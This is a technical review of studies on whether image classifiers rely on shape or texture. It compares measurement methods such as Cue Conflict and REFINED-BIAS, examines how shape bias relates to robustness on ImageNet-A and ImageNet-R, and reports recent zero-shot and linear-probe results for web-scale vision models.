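Style transfer changes the texture of the whole image, so in an airplane image with a clock texture, clocks cover the sky as well as the plane. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* argues that this favours texture answers, because convolutional networks add up evidence from every position in the image.

The texture cue includes colour and small pieces of shape, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised the round outline of one small clock rather than a repeating pattern.

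The two cues also differ in strength from picture to picture. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard made unrecognisable by elephant skin and a bear hidden by clocks. When 22 people labelled both cues, they agreed much more about the shape (Fleiss' kappa 0.73) than about the texture (0.29), where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hard-to-see textures would raise people's shape bias and textured backgrounds would lower that of networks, so both flaws could widen the gap between people and networks.

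Another objection concerns the 16 outline icons that people clicked. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, suggest that people may often have noticed both cues, and that the icons then led them to choose shape. Repeating the experiment with written labels would test this. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* used written labels, but with different pictures, so it doesn't show how much the icons mattered.

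### Taking away the background texture

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) first used artificial pictures to test how a cue's strength affects a network's preference for it. Each picture showed two of ten features (three shapes, three textures and four colours) on a black background. For example, a network might learn that a plus with a red circle means class 1 and a square with a blue circle means class 2. Its answer to a plus with a blue circle then shows whether it prefers the shape or the colour.

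The networks tended to rely on the feature that covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the large and small features also swapped which one the networks relied on, and none of shape, texture or colour had a general advantage. The networks also relied less on a feature if its colour varied, it resembled another feature, or it was missing from some of its class's training pictures.

The same study then tested one unchanged ResNet-50 on altered versions of the cue-conflict pictures. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported shape bias and the share of pictures for which the network's answer matched either cue.

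| Change to the pictures | Shape bias | Matches shape | Matches texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

A white background tripled the number of shape answers. It removes texture but also gives the object a crisp edge, so both the texture and shape cues change. The landscape background is a useful comparison because it removes the conflicting texture without leaving the area around the object blank. With the landscape background, the network preferred shape only slightly.

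Shrinking the object strengthens shape relative to texture, because halving its width and height halves the length of its contours but cuts its surface area to a quarter. At 25% size, the network's answers matched the shape less often than at 50%, but shape bias still rose slightly because texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

These results seem to conflict with experiments by Geirhos and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues, in which networks still gave many texture answers for texture-filled silhouettes on a white background. Both *Signal Strength and Noise* and Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the difference lies inside the object. Style transfer keeps some inner contours, such as a car's windows, while a silhouette filled with a cut-out loses them.

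The experiments show that ResNet-50's preference for texture depends on the pictures. But networks still differ from people, who gave shape answers about 96% of the time even on the original pictures, which had full texture backgrounds. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its background, which would itself be a difference from human vision.

### A matching task for children

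From about age two, children who learn that a new object is called a "dax" tend to apply the word to other objects of the same shape, rather than to those of the same colour or texture. Psychologists test this by showing a child the dax, then one object with the same shape and another with the same texture, and asking which is also a dax.

Tartaglini and colleagues adapted this task for networks. They ran each of the three pictures through a network and recorded the activations in the last layer before the class outputs. If the first picture's activations were more similar to those of the shape match than to those of the texture match, they counted the trial as a shape choice. This method uses every trial, unlike the usual shape-bias formula, and also works for untrained networks and unfamiliar objects.

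On the original cue-conflict pictures, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of trials. The researchers then faded the background to white in five steps. All the networks chose shape more often as the background faded, and ResNet-50 ended with a slight preference for shape. The vision transformers ended up choosing shape 70% to 80% of the time.

An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape fairly often, which suggested a flaw in the task. The matching shapes came from the same photograph and were in the same position, so a network could match them by overlapping pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore changed the size of the objects and moved them to random positions. All the networks still chose shape in more than half the trials.

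The preference for shape was weaker for 256 new pictures that combined 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large. When the objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape about half the time, as expected by chance, and the trained one chose it more often. Training on ImageNet thus seems to make a ResNet-50 somewhat more sensitive to shape, even for objects it has never seen.

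The task measures preference, so a network can match two copies of a cat's outline without recognising either as a cat. But when Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the background experiment with ordinary classification, using the networks trained on labels, the pattern was very similar.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) avoids conflicting cues and measures reliance. The researchers took 800 photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

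- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. A cat's fur becomes smooth, but the edge between the cat and the sofa stays fairly sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to grey.
- To disrupt global shape, they cut it into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.

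Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 ms. They chose among 16 written labels or clicked "not clear". For each group or network, the table shows the share of its original accuracy that it kept.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
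| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture, so it probably doesn't recognise objects mainly by fine surface detail. The 6-by-6 shuffle lowered its accuracy far more. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape, and that this may explain the texture answers in Cue Conflict. They also conclude that this reliance isn't built into convolutional networks, since modern training raised the same architecture's score from 28% to 62%.

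The results still support the weaker claim that the standard ResNet-50 relied on texture more than people did. After smoothing, the network lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost only 2%.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the classes, since texture helps most with fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy under the same kind of smoothing and 24% under the 6-by-6 shuffle. The filter can detect reliance on texture, since the same method found a much stronger reliance in networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures, where classes such as farmland have no fixed outline.

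The scoring rule changed the results somewhat, but not their order. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the classes in each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was more than 0.5. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50's score rose from 28% to 36% for the 6-by-6 shuffle and from 80% to 84% for reduced texture.

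### Does a 6-by-6 shuffle remove only local shape?

The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so each piece is about 75 pixels wide in the 3-by-3 grid and 37 in the 6-by-6 grid. If a dog fills the frame, a large piece may contain most of its head. The smaller pieces separate the eyes from the muzzle and cut through the ears. The fur within each piece is unchanged, so the researchers treat the shuffle as a way to disrupt shape and preserve texture.

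The finer shuffle also scrambles the overall arrangement more thoroughly than the 3-by-3 shuffle, so the fall from 83% to 28% can't come from losing local shape alone. It breaks up coarse textures whose elements are wider than a piece, such as a row of bottles, and creates false straight edges wherever two unrelated pieces meet.

The researchers measured the effect of the false edges by copying thin strips from along the seams of a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. They did this for 2-by-2, 4-by-4 and 8-by-8 grids, but not for 6-by-6.

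| Network | Grid | Accuracy kept with seams only | Accuracy kept with full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4-by-4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8-by-8 | 54% | 7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 8-by-8 | 91% | 35% |

Seams alone produced 40% to 50% of the standard ResNet-50's loss. They hardly affected ConvNeXtV2, so most of its loss came from moving the pieces. Modern training pastes rectangles from one photograph into another and erases other rectangles, so part of its benefit may also come from making networks familiar with seams. The researchers acknowledge that this training resembles their test.

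Another problem is that the shuffle removes more of its cue than the filter does, so comparing them is not a fair way to find out which cue matters more. According to the study's measurements, a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the fine detail in a picture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of its edge structure. The 18% is also difficult to interpret because the measurement compares edges at the same positions, so moving a piece lowers the figure even if every contour inside the piece is intact.

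The shuffle is good evidence that the standard ResNet-50 needs more than a collection of small, correctly textured pieces, but weaker evidence that it needs local shape in particular.

### Measuring each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues object to the shape-bias formula as well as to the pictures. Suppose one network matches the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%, while another matches them in 80% and 20%. The formula gives both the same shape bias:

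$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

The first network matched one of the two cues in 10% of the pictures, and the second did so in all of them. The ratio doesn't show this tenfold difference because it cancels out.

Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, tests how well a network recognizes shape and texture separately. It has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 classes, and each image contains only one of the two cues. For the ten shape classes, such as hourglass, software isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the ten texture classes, such as strawberry, it cuts patches from inside the object, so that they contain no outline, and rearranges them to fill the picture.

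The score depends on how highly a network ranks the correct class among all 1,000. If the correct class has rank $r_i$ for picture $i$, the sensitivity to a cue over $N$ pictures is the average reciprocal rank:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A picture scores 1 if the network ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Sensitivity is the average of these scores, so three pictures with those ranks give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Accuracy would count only the first picture, so second place would score the same as hundredth.

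Kim and colleagues then divide texture sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities and call the result texture preference. For an ordinary ResNet-50, they report 0.49, compared with 0.77 on Cue Conflict. (The sensitivities they list for this network give 0.50.) This is again a ratio, but the two sensitivities show what lies behind it:

| Network | Shape bias on Cue Conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
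|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22.2% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 20.5% | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.429 | 0.503 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 6.5% | 0.052 | 0.719 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias but recognises contours worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. Modern training greatly improved the recognition of contours without raising shape bias. As expected of a network that relies on tiny patches, the BagNet recognises textures well but contours hardly at all.

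Cue Conflict measures which cue a network follows when the shape and texture in a picture conflict. REFINED-BIAS compares how well a network recognises objects such as hourglasses from their contours with how well it recognises objects such as strawberries from their surfaces. Because the two tests measure different things, the fall from 0.77 to 0.49 doesn't mean that the original measurement was wrong by 0.28. A value near 0.5 supports the claim that ResNet-50 can use both cues about equally well, but only when each cue appears alone and on classes for which it is distinctive.

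Kim and colleagues tested four types of training that should make networks use shape more, and all four raised shape preference on REFINED-BIAS. When they replaced its 20 classes with less distinctive ones, none had a statistically significant effect.

They ran the same check on Cue Conflict and on the tests from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and from Tartaglini and colleagues. None of these tests showed the expected increase for all four types. This favours REFINED-BIAS if the training works as intended, but a test could also fail the check because the training doesn't. White contours on black are also unfamiliar to most networks, but the modern training in the table sometimes inverts the bright tones of a picture, which may have made such drawings more familiar.

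### A newer method that agrees with Cue Conflict

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) also avoids style transfer, but its results support the original ranking of networks. The researchers made two versions of each of 1,200 photographs from the 16 categories. For the shape version, they smoothed the photograph in 16,384 small steps that spread colour along edges but only weakly across them. For the texture version, they divided the frame into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random part of the same photograph.

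Their score compares a network's accuracy on the shape version, $Q_S$, with its accuracy on the texture version, $Q_T$. They first divide each by its average over 43 networks, $s$ or $t$:

$$S = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}$$

ResNet-50 got 24.3% of the shape versions and 84.3% of the texture versions right, which gives a score of 0.30. A score of 0.5 means that a network's balance between shape and texture is typical of the 43 networks, not that it uses the two equally. But the ranking of the networks doesn't depend on the averages. It closely matches their ranking by shape bias on Cue Conflict, with a rank correlation of 0.905 (1 would mean the same order).

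Accuracy on the shape version alone correlates slightly better with the Cue Conflict ranking, at 0.925. Networks with a high shape bias also tend to be more accurate on the texture version, with a correlation of 0.41. They therefore differ from other networks in their ability to recognise objects without texture, not in being poor at using it. So the order of networks on Cue Conflict does seem to reflect a real difference in ability, even though the level of shape bias changes greatly with the background.

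The results for ResNet-50 are nearly the reverse of those in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that ResNet-50 kept in each study.

| Change to the photographs | *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* | Heinert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texture reduced | 80% | 25% |
| 8-by-8 shuffle | 7% | 77% |

The difference in the first row probably comes mostly from how strongly the images were smoothed. A bilateral filter leaves about half of the fine detail, while thousands of smoothing steps leave far less. The two figures are compatible if ResNet-50 can still classify images when texture is weakened but not when it is almost gone.

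The second row is harder to explain, because both studies cut a photograph into 64 squares and shuffle them in the same way. Training may account for some of the difference. Heinert and colleagues took their ResNet-50 from the timm library. The other study's ResNet-50 with modern training also came from timm, and it kept 34% of its accuracy on the 8-by-8 shuffle. Even if both studies used the same weights, a gap of more than 40 points would remain. The stricter scoring rule is unlikely to explain that gap, since dropping the rule raised the 6-by-6 results by less than 10 points.

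Heinert and colleagues decided against square pieces because the results varied so much between architectures. VGG-16 classified 25% of the 8-by-8 shuffled pictures correctly, while ResNet-50 classified 76% correctly. When they used these pictures as the texture version, the correlation with Cue Conflict fell from 0.905 to 0.268.

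## Whether shape bias predicts accuracy on the other tests

Networks with a higher shape bias tend to be better at recognising objects in images without texture. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues also claimed that relying on shape makes a network more accurate and more robust in general. Their evidence came from one intervention, training on Stylized-ImageNet. Other groups later ran the resulting networks on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, so readers can compare the effects of this training across tests.

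### How Stylized-ImageNet removes texture as a clue

Stylized-ImageNet contains every ImageNet photograph once, with its original label, repainted in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The software, AdaIN, takes the feature maps that a network computes from the photograph, changes the mean and spread of each map to match those of the painting, and turns the result back into a picture. It does this in a single pass. The method used to make Cue Conflict adjusts the pixels repeatedly, which would have taken far too long for more than a million images. Using a different method also meant that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not do well on Cue Conflict merely by learning the quirks of one program.

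A ring-tailed lemur keeps roughly its outline and pose, but brushstrokes replace the texture of its fur. The next lemur takes its texture from a different painting, which may also be used for a teapot, so texture no longer helps to identify the class. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with BagNets, models that can use only small patches of an image. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Photographs | Stylized images, after training on them |
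|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Stylizing the images lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 points and that of the BagNet with the smallest patches by 60. That BagNet still scored 10%, which is 20 times the chance level, so some local information survives.

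A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs got 16.4% of the stylized images right, while one trained on stylized images got 82.6% of photographs right. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that features learned from stylized images carry over well to photographs. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because they started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

### Three recipes and three different networks

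The well-known rise in shape bias from 22% to 81% came from training a network on stylized images alone. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on stylized images and photographs together, then trained a copy of it further on photographs. The table combines their results with shape biases from Kim and colleagues for the last two networks, and with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A scores from Gavrikov and Keuper.

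| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Corruption error | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22% | 76.1% | 36.2% | 0.03% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylized images | 81% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 2.39% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both together | 37% | 74.6% | 41.6% | 1.91% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both together, then photographs | 23% | 76.7% | 38.9% | 2.23% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

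Corruption error is a network's error on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. It is measured relative to AlexNet's error, and lower is better. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects and draws boxes around them, and higher is better.

The network with by far the highest shape bias has the lowest ImageNet accuracy, the worst corruption error and no gain in detection. Its results vary widely by type of corruption. It handles noise better than the ordinary network does, but it handles blur, changes in brightness and JPEG compression worse. The best detector is the network whose shape bias has fallen back to 23%. These results don't fit the idea that shape bias explains the gain in detection, which Geirhos and colleagues attribute to shape-based features.

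None of the recipes improved accuracy on ImageNet-A by much. The ordinary network scored 0.03% because of the filter, so it is a poor baseline. A better one is a ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper list as adversarially trained with zero perturbation, which amounts to ordinary retraining. It scored 1.85%, within about half a point of all three stylized networks.

In their 2020 study, Hendrycks and colleagues report that style-transfer augmentation cut the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.5%. The network they tested has an ImageNet error of 25.4% and a corruption error of 69.3, which match the network trained on both kinds of image. The gain of 5.4 points therefore came with a shape bias of about 37%. The rise in shape bias to 81% came from a different network, so it would be a mistake to cite it and the gain on ImageNet-R as one result.

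For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues reported an accuracy gain of 0.13 percentage points in 2019, or about ten of the 7,500 photographs. In their 2020 study, accuracy fell from 2.2% to 2.0%. Both changes are too small for their direction to matter much.

The table favours shape bias if ImageNet-R accuracy is measured relative to each network's ImageNet accuracy. The four networks then rank in the same order as they do by shape bias. The network trained only on stylized images ranks first. It lost 16 points on ImageNet and still beat the ordinary network on ImageNet-R. But it classifies fewer renditions correctly than the network trained on both stylized and ordinary images, and far fewer photographs.

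### Which methods help on which test

Hendrycks and colleagues' 2020 summary gives each method a plus or a minus on each test. Larger networks get a plus on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Augmentation gets a plus only on ImageNet-R, while self-attention and pretraining on ImageNet-21K get one only on ImageNet-A. A minus can mean that a method did harm or that there was no evidence that it helped, so the underlying numbers are more informative. The last two columns give the change from an ordinary ResNet-50, which scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A and 36.1% on ImageNet-R.

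| Change to ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A (points) | ImageNet-R (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | – | – |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 77.6% | +9.2 | +1.1 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 77.6% | +4.7 | +0.7 |
| More layers (ResNet-152) | 78.3% | +3.9 | +5.2 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | +1.3 | +6.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | +1.7 | +10.7 |
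| Style transfer | 74.6% | −0.2 | +5.4 |

Higher ImageNet accuracy explains part of the first pattern, because just above ResNet-50's level, a small gain on ImageNet comes with a large gain on ImageNet-A. It can't explain all of it, because pretraining, self-attention and AugMix reach almost the same ImageNet accuracy but add 9.2, 4.7 and 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, respectively.

The contrast makes sense because the tests are hard for different reasons. Training on fourteen million more photographs gives a network more examples of the difficult scenes found in ImageNet-A, and self-attention, which relates distant parts of a picture, may also help with them. Neither provides examples of the drawings and embroidery in ImageNet-R. Distorting the surfaces in the training images prepares a network for the changed surfaces in ImageNet-R, but not for natural objects in difficult scenes.

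The rule does not hold for every kind of augmentation, however. In the 2019 study, CutMix added about 5 points on ImageNet-A. It pastes over part of the object but leaves surfaces intact, which is closer to the difficulties in ImageNet-A. The two tests thus measure largely different abilities, and a single number such as shape bias would probably not predict both well.

### Forty-eight ResNet-50s

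A pattern across only a few methods could be a coincidence. Gavrikov and Keuper collected 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, and none was trained on images outside ImageNet. The set includes 15 networks from an adversarial-training series, 12 with other augmentations, 10 with modern training recipes, six contrastive learners and the three stylized networks. They ran every test on the same system with the same image preparation, because they had found that these details often differ between published scores.

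They measured association with Spearman's rank correlation and counted a correlation as significant if random reshuffling would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. This test treats the networks as independent, but the 15 in the adversarial series share nearly all their settings, so the evidence is weaker than 48 independent networks would provide.

Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and two similar sets. Among networks without adversarial training, it had a moderate positive correlation with the average score on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylized images. That average favors the two networks whose final training included stylized images. They scored about 91% on the stylized images, while the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 37%.

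Adversarial training gave a different pattern. These are the results for one series, in which the permitted perturbation grows from row to row:

| Perturbation strength | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 75.8% | 35.8% | 1.85% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 73.7% | 39.4% | 2.29% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 41.0% | 2.20% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 69.1% | 39.3% | 2.39% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 63.9% | 38.9% | 2.29% |
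| 8 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 34.8% | 2.11% |

Shape bias rises all the way, while accuracy on ImageNet-R rises by 5 points and then falls below its starting level. ImageNet-A hardly moves.

On ImageNet-A, only networks with a strong texture bias did noticeably better than the rest. The best of the 48 networks scored 16.7% and had a shape bias of 0.17. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues in ImageNet-A may be related to shape, and that a network needs some texture bias to overcome them. A simpler explanation is that the best networks on this test all come from modern training recipes and score about 80% on ImageNet, well above the point where ImageNet-A scores begin to climb. The networks with a high shape bias do no better than an ordinary ResNet-50. The network with the strongest texture bias (a shape bias of 0.13) scored 10.4 points below the best, so texture bias alone is not enough.

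### One augmentation at a time

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* trains a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes 39 times, each time adding copies of the pictures altered in only one way, such as rotation, blur or darkening. It then tests the networks on the 17 shifted sets of the 2021 benchmark that compares models with people. Five of these sets, including Silhouette and Cue Conflict, change the style of the pictures, and the other 12 degrade them, for example with noise or blur.

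As shape bias rose, accuracy on the style sets usually rose and accuracy on the degraded sets fell. An average over all 17 sets does not show this pattern. The study concludes that choosing augmentations for their effect on shape bias is bad practice.

Shape bias is linked to accuracy on the five style sets partly because it is measured on one of them, Cue Conflict. A network that gives more shape answers there will normally score higher on both measures.

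Some augmentations raised accuracy on all three kinds of image. Shifting pictures sideways, for example, raised it from 89.1% to 92.2% on ordinary photographs, from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style sets and from 43.0% to 46.8% on the degraded sets. The augmented training sets were twice as large as the baseline's, so longer training may account for a little of the gain. Each augmentation also had only one network, so small differences between augmentations are unreliable.

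### Why the correlation with ImageNet accuracy changes sign

Studies that use Cue Conflict disagree about whether shape or texture goes with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues reproduced both results. When they fixed the architecture and varied the training, networks with a stronger texture preference were more accurate. When they fixed the training and varied the architecture, networks with a stronger shape preference were more accurate. A few of their networks show the reversal:

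| What varies | Network | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 56.1% |
| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22% | 76.1% |
| Training | ResNet-50, modern training | 19% | 80.3% |
| Architecture | BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 6% | 64.2% |
| Architecture | VGG-16 | 11% | 73.4% |
| Architecture | ResNet-152 | 29% | 78.3% |

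Strong adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, which raises its shape bias and lowers its accuracy. Modern training recipes improve accuracy but leave shape bias slightly lower. Networks trained with them still recognise both shape and texture better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on Kim and colleagues' test, so they haven't replaced shape with texture.

A major difference between convolutional architectures is the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one of the network's final features. It is 9 pixels wide in the smallest BagNet and, in theory, 1,451 in ResNet-152. Kim and colleagues found that networks with larger receptive fields tended to recognize contours better (a rank correlation of 0.94), while those with smaller ones tended to recognize textures better (0.91). A larger receptive field allows a network to relate an object's parts, and networks with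 larger fields also tend to be more accurate.

The positive correlation across architectures depends heavily on three unusual networks, the BagNets. For the 14 convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues list, the Pearson correlation between shape bias over the restricted classes and ImageNet accuracy is about 0.53. It drops to about 0.22 without the BagNets.

Kim and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that Cue Conflict is unreliable, since their own measure links shape preference to accuracy in both comparisons. But a correlation can change sign even when the measurement is sound. Shape bias is a balance between two abilities, and accuracy can improve while that balance shifts in either direction.

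### Shape bias or the augmentation itself

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness of their networks trained on stylized images to the shape-based features the networks learned. Noise, rain and snow easily distort a texture, they argue, while an object's shape stays fairly stable. An alternative explanation is that training on varied, distorted images improves robustness directly, and that a higher shape bias is a side effect.

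On ImageNet-R, shape bias does have some predictive value if one compares networks that are about equally good on ordinary photographs. These six from Gavrikov and Keuper all score between 74% and 77% on ImageNet:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| DINO (contrastive) | 0.18 | 30.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 36.2% |
| PRIME (random simple distortions) | 0.32 | 42.2% |
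| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 0.33 | 37.1% |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.34 | 38.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 46.8% |

Of the three networks in the middle, PRIME has the lowest shape bias, but its accuracy is 4 to 5 points higher than that of the other two. If shape bias itself produced the accuracy, all three should do about equally well. Like DeepAugment and AugMix, PRIME trains on heavily distorted pictures.

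In a second case, further training on photographs brought the stylized network's shape bias down to 23%, close to the ordinary network's 22%. The stylized network still scored nearly 3 points higher than the ordinary one on ImageNet-R and had a lower corruption error.

The most direct experiment would raise shape bias and measure whether robustness improves. Gavrikov and Keuper cite a 2021 study by Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues, whose augmentation raised shape bias without making networks more robust to common corruptions. *Clarifying Myths* objects that this method kept only the edges in the training pictures, and that the corruptions in the test were too few and too unlike natural ones. The result is still evidence against the claim that more shape bias is enough to improve robustness.

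Damaging a network can even raise its shape bias. Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the precision of the weights in trained ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Shape bias on Cue Conflict rose as ImageNet accuracy fell, and the networks became worse at recognising both contours and textures.

This evidence is against shape bias as the cause, but shape could still matter. On the test by Kim and colleagues, where 1 is a perfect score, the stylized network with further training on photographs scored 0.68 for contours and the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56, although their shape biases are nearly equal. Better use of contours could therefore explain part of the stylized network's lead on ImageNet-R. It can't be the whole explanation for such gains, because a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe (timm's A3) also recognised contours much better than the ordinary network but did no better on ImageNet-R,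 scoring 35.9% against 36.2%.

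## Results for models trained on web-scale data

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, and the best scored 16.7% on ImageNet-A. Current models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images score around 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested an early example in 2020, a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images. The pretraining cut its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%, but they could not say whether renditions were still a distribution shift for this network.

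OpenAI's CLIP (2021) closed much of the remaining gap, and its ViT-L-14 version scored 87.7% on ImageNet-R. BASIC (2021), a larger model of the same kind, scored 85.6% on ImageNet-A.

### Choosing the class names

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture and dissimilar when it belongs to another picture. To classify a picture, the scorer writes a short text for every class and takes the class whose text is most similar to the picture:

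$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{u(x)\cdot v_y}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert v_y\rVert}$$

Here $u(x)$ is the list for picture $x$, $v_y$ is the list for the text of class $y$, and $C$ is the set of classes for which the scorer wrote a text. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

Unlike an ImageNet network, a zero-shot model has no fixed set of classes, so whoever writes the list of class names chooses the label space. Leaving 800 of the 1,000 ImageNet names off the list gives the same answers as restricted scoring, which ignores the scores for those 800 classes, because each text's similarity to the picture doesn't depend on the other texts. Whoever writes the list also chooses the wording, which can be ambiguous. "A photo of a crane" fits both a bird and a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each.

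The length of the class list also affects the accuracy of current models. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. The largest model, PEcore G, scored 88.2% on the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet and 79.0% on all 313. The smallest, PEcore B, fell further, from 71.9% to 58.3%. Some of the drop may come from the added objects rather than the longer list of names.

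Bolya and colleagues describe each class with dozens of texts instead of one. Their list for ImageNet tests includes "a blurry photo of a" and phrases that mention tattoos, graffiti, sculptures, cartoons, origami, embroidery, plush toys and video games. Hendrycks and colleagues typed nearly the same words into Flickr to collect ImageNet-R, so the texts name the kinds of media in the test. The texts can help only if the model has learned what an embroidered or folded object looks like. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no equivalent of them.

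### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The zero-shot results below come from Bolya and colleagues, except those for the newest model, which come from *TuringViT* (2026), a paper by the carmaker XPeng. The other results come from *DINOv3* (2025) and use a linear probe, a single layer trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs while the image encoder stays frozen. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and the other models from images with captions.

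| Model | Year | Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | 2021 | Zero-shot | 85.7% | 85.6% | 95.7% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 2025 | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% |
| PEcore G | 2025 | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 92.6% | 96.5% |
| TuringViT-24L | 2026 | Zero-shot | 83.9% | 89.7% | 95.3% |
| DINOv2 g | 2023 | Linear probe | 87.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 2025 | Linear probe | 89.1% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
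| PEcore G | 2025 | Linear probe | 89.3% | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| DINOv3 7B | 2025 | Linear probe | 88.4% | 86.9% | 91.1% |

The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes. The three papers' descriptions of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R don't specify whether models chose among 200 classes or 1,000. Zero-shot scores are about 11 points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, which suggests they chose among 200.

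ImageNet-R no longer separates the best zero-shot models. The top score rose by less than one point between 2021 and 2025, and the gap between SigLIP 2 and PEcore G is about 30 pictures out of 30,000, or 0.1 points. Bolya and colleagues tried both cropping each picture to its centre and squashing the whole picture into a square, and reported the better result for each model and test. A gap this small could easily come from such choices.

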